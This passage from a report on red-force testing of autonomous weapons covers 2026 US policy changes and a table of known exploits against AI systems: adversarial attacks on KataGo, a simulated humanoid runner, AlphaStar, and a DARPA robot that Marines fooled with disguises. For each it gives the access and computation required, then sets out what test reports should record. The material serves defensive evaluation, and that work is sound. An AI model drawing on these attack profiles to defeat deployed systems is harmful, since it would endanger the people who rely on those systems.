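The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems, so the invented patrol drone would fall outside it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't specify how many attackers to train, what access to give them or how much computation to use. It leaves detailed testing standards to other officials, including the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic tests of major weapons.

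In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described the testing and review requirements of the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which according to CSIS ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego's letter also raised concerns about the "compressed" schedule.

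CSIS argues that the new version should treat software that chooses targets and directs many drones as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. A red force would then have to test that software too, and deceiving it once could misdirect every drone it controls.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The bill would write into law the existing review process and the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give testers real cases to compare with what a red force finds. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

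The Senate draft gives the operational test office the main responsibility for this testing. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. A learned red force needs new attackers after every significant change to a weapon, and the cut would make it much harder to train them, even if the law requires the testing.

### Which known exploits would meet the standard

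Three questions help to decide whether a countermeasure is realistic and practicable. Can a person, or equipment that an enemy has, carry it out? Does it work against the version in service? And what access and computation does it take? Here are the answers for some of the exploits from games, simulations and field tests:

| Exploit | Who carried it out | Other versions of the system | Access and computation |
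|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attack on KataGo | A trained attacker and strong amateurs | New forms beat retrained networks, and people beat other programs | 2,223 GPU-days and a copy to query, but only game records to copy it |
| Passing attack on KataGo | A trained attacker | Fails against the patched version and against 32 visits | 20.4 GPU-days and a copy to query |
| Lying down in front of the humanoid runner | A simulated robot | Mostly fails against a retrained runner | About eight hours on four processor cores, with unlimited games |
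| Raids that turned AlphaStar's army round | One professional player | No known test | A live game and no computation |
| Disguises that fooled DARPA's robot | Eight Marines | No known test | One day near the robot and no computation |

The ring attack and the Marines' disguises have the best claim to being practicable, because people have carried them out against working systems. The passing attack would not be practicable against a KataGo that searches normally. The humanoid result is undecided, since nobody appears to have tried it on a real robot.

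An exploit that looks impractical today is worth keeping on file and testing again later. Someone may find an easier way to produce it, and an enemy that captures a working weapon gains the kind of access that KataGo's attackers had. An exploit that fails against a new version may also work again after more training, so testers should try it both unchanged and retrained.

### What a test report should record

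Someone who reads the results of a red-force test needs enough detail to judge how hard the attackers tried and which system they faced. A useful report would record at least the following:

- *The attacker's access.* This covers whether it could read the system's weights, query a copy or only observe its behaviour, and how many practice runs it had. A failed search means more if the attacker had more access than an enemy would.
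- *The computation used.* The total should include failed training runs and anything inherited from earlier attackers. The extra computation needed to adapt an existing attacker belongs in a separate figure, because an enemy may already have that attacker.
- *The exact version of the victim.* Settings matter as much as software, since the passing attack worked on KataGo only when it searched very little or not at all.
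- *The number of attackers and how they differed.* Five attackers that differ only in their random starting points are a narrower test than five with different rewards or training methods. The report should include the ones that failed.
- *The win rate of each attacker.* Each figure needs the number of runs behind it and a confidence interval.

An average can't replace the separate win rates because it hides how much they differ. In round 1 of the invented test, the five attackers won 77% of their runs on average, but four of them won more than 90% and the fifth hardly ever won. An average can also make a serious weakness look trivial. If one attacker in 50 always wins and the others never do, the average is 2%, the same as if all 50 won 2% of the time, but an enemy would use the one that always wins. Similarly, the overall human win rate of about 0.6% at OpenAI's public Dota 2 event included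 a team that won ten games.

A test report needs both the best result and the spread, and published research has some good examples of how to show them. Tseng and colleagues plot a separate curve for each attacker's win rate as the victim searches more, with a 95% interval. Gleave and colleagues plot the median, best and worst win rates of their five attackers during training, though their summary of results uses only the best attacker for each victim.
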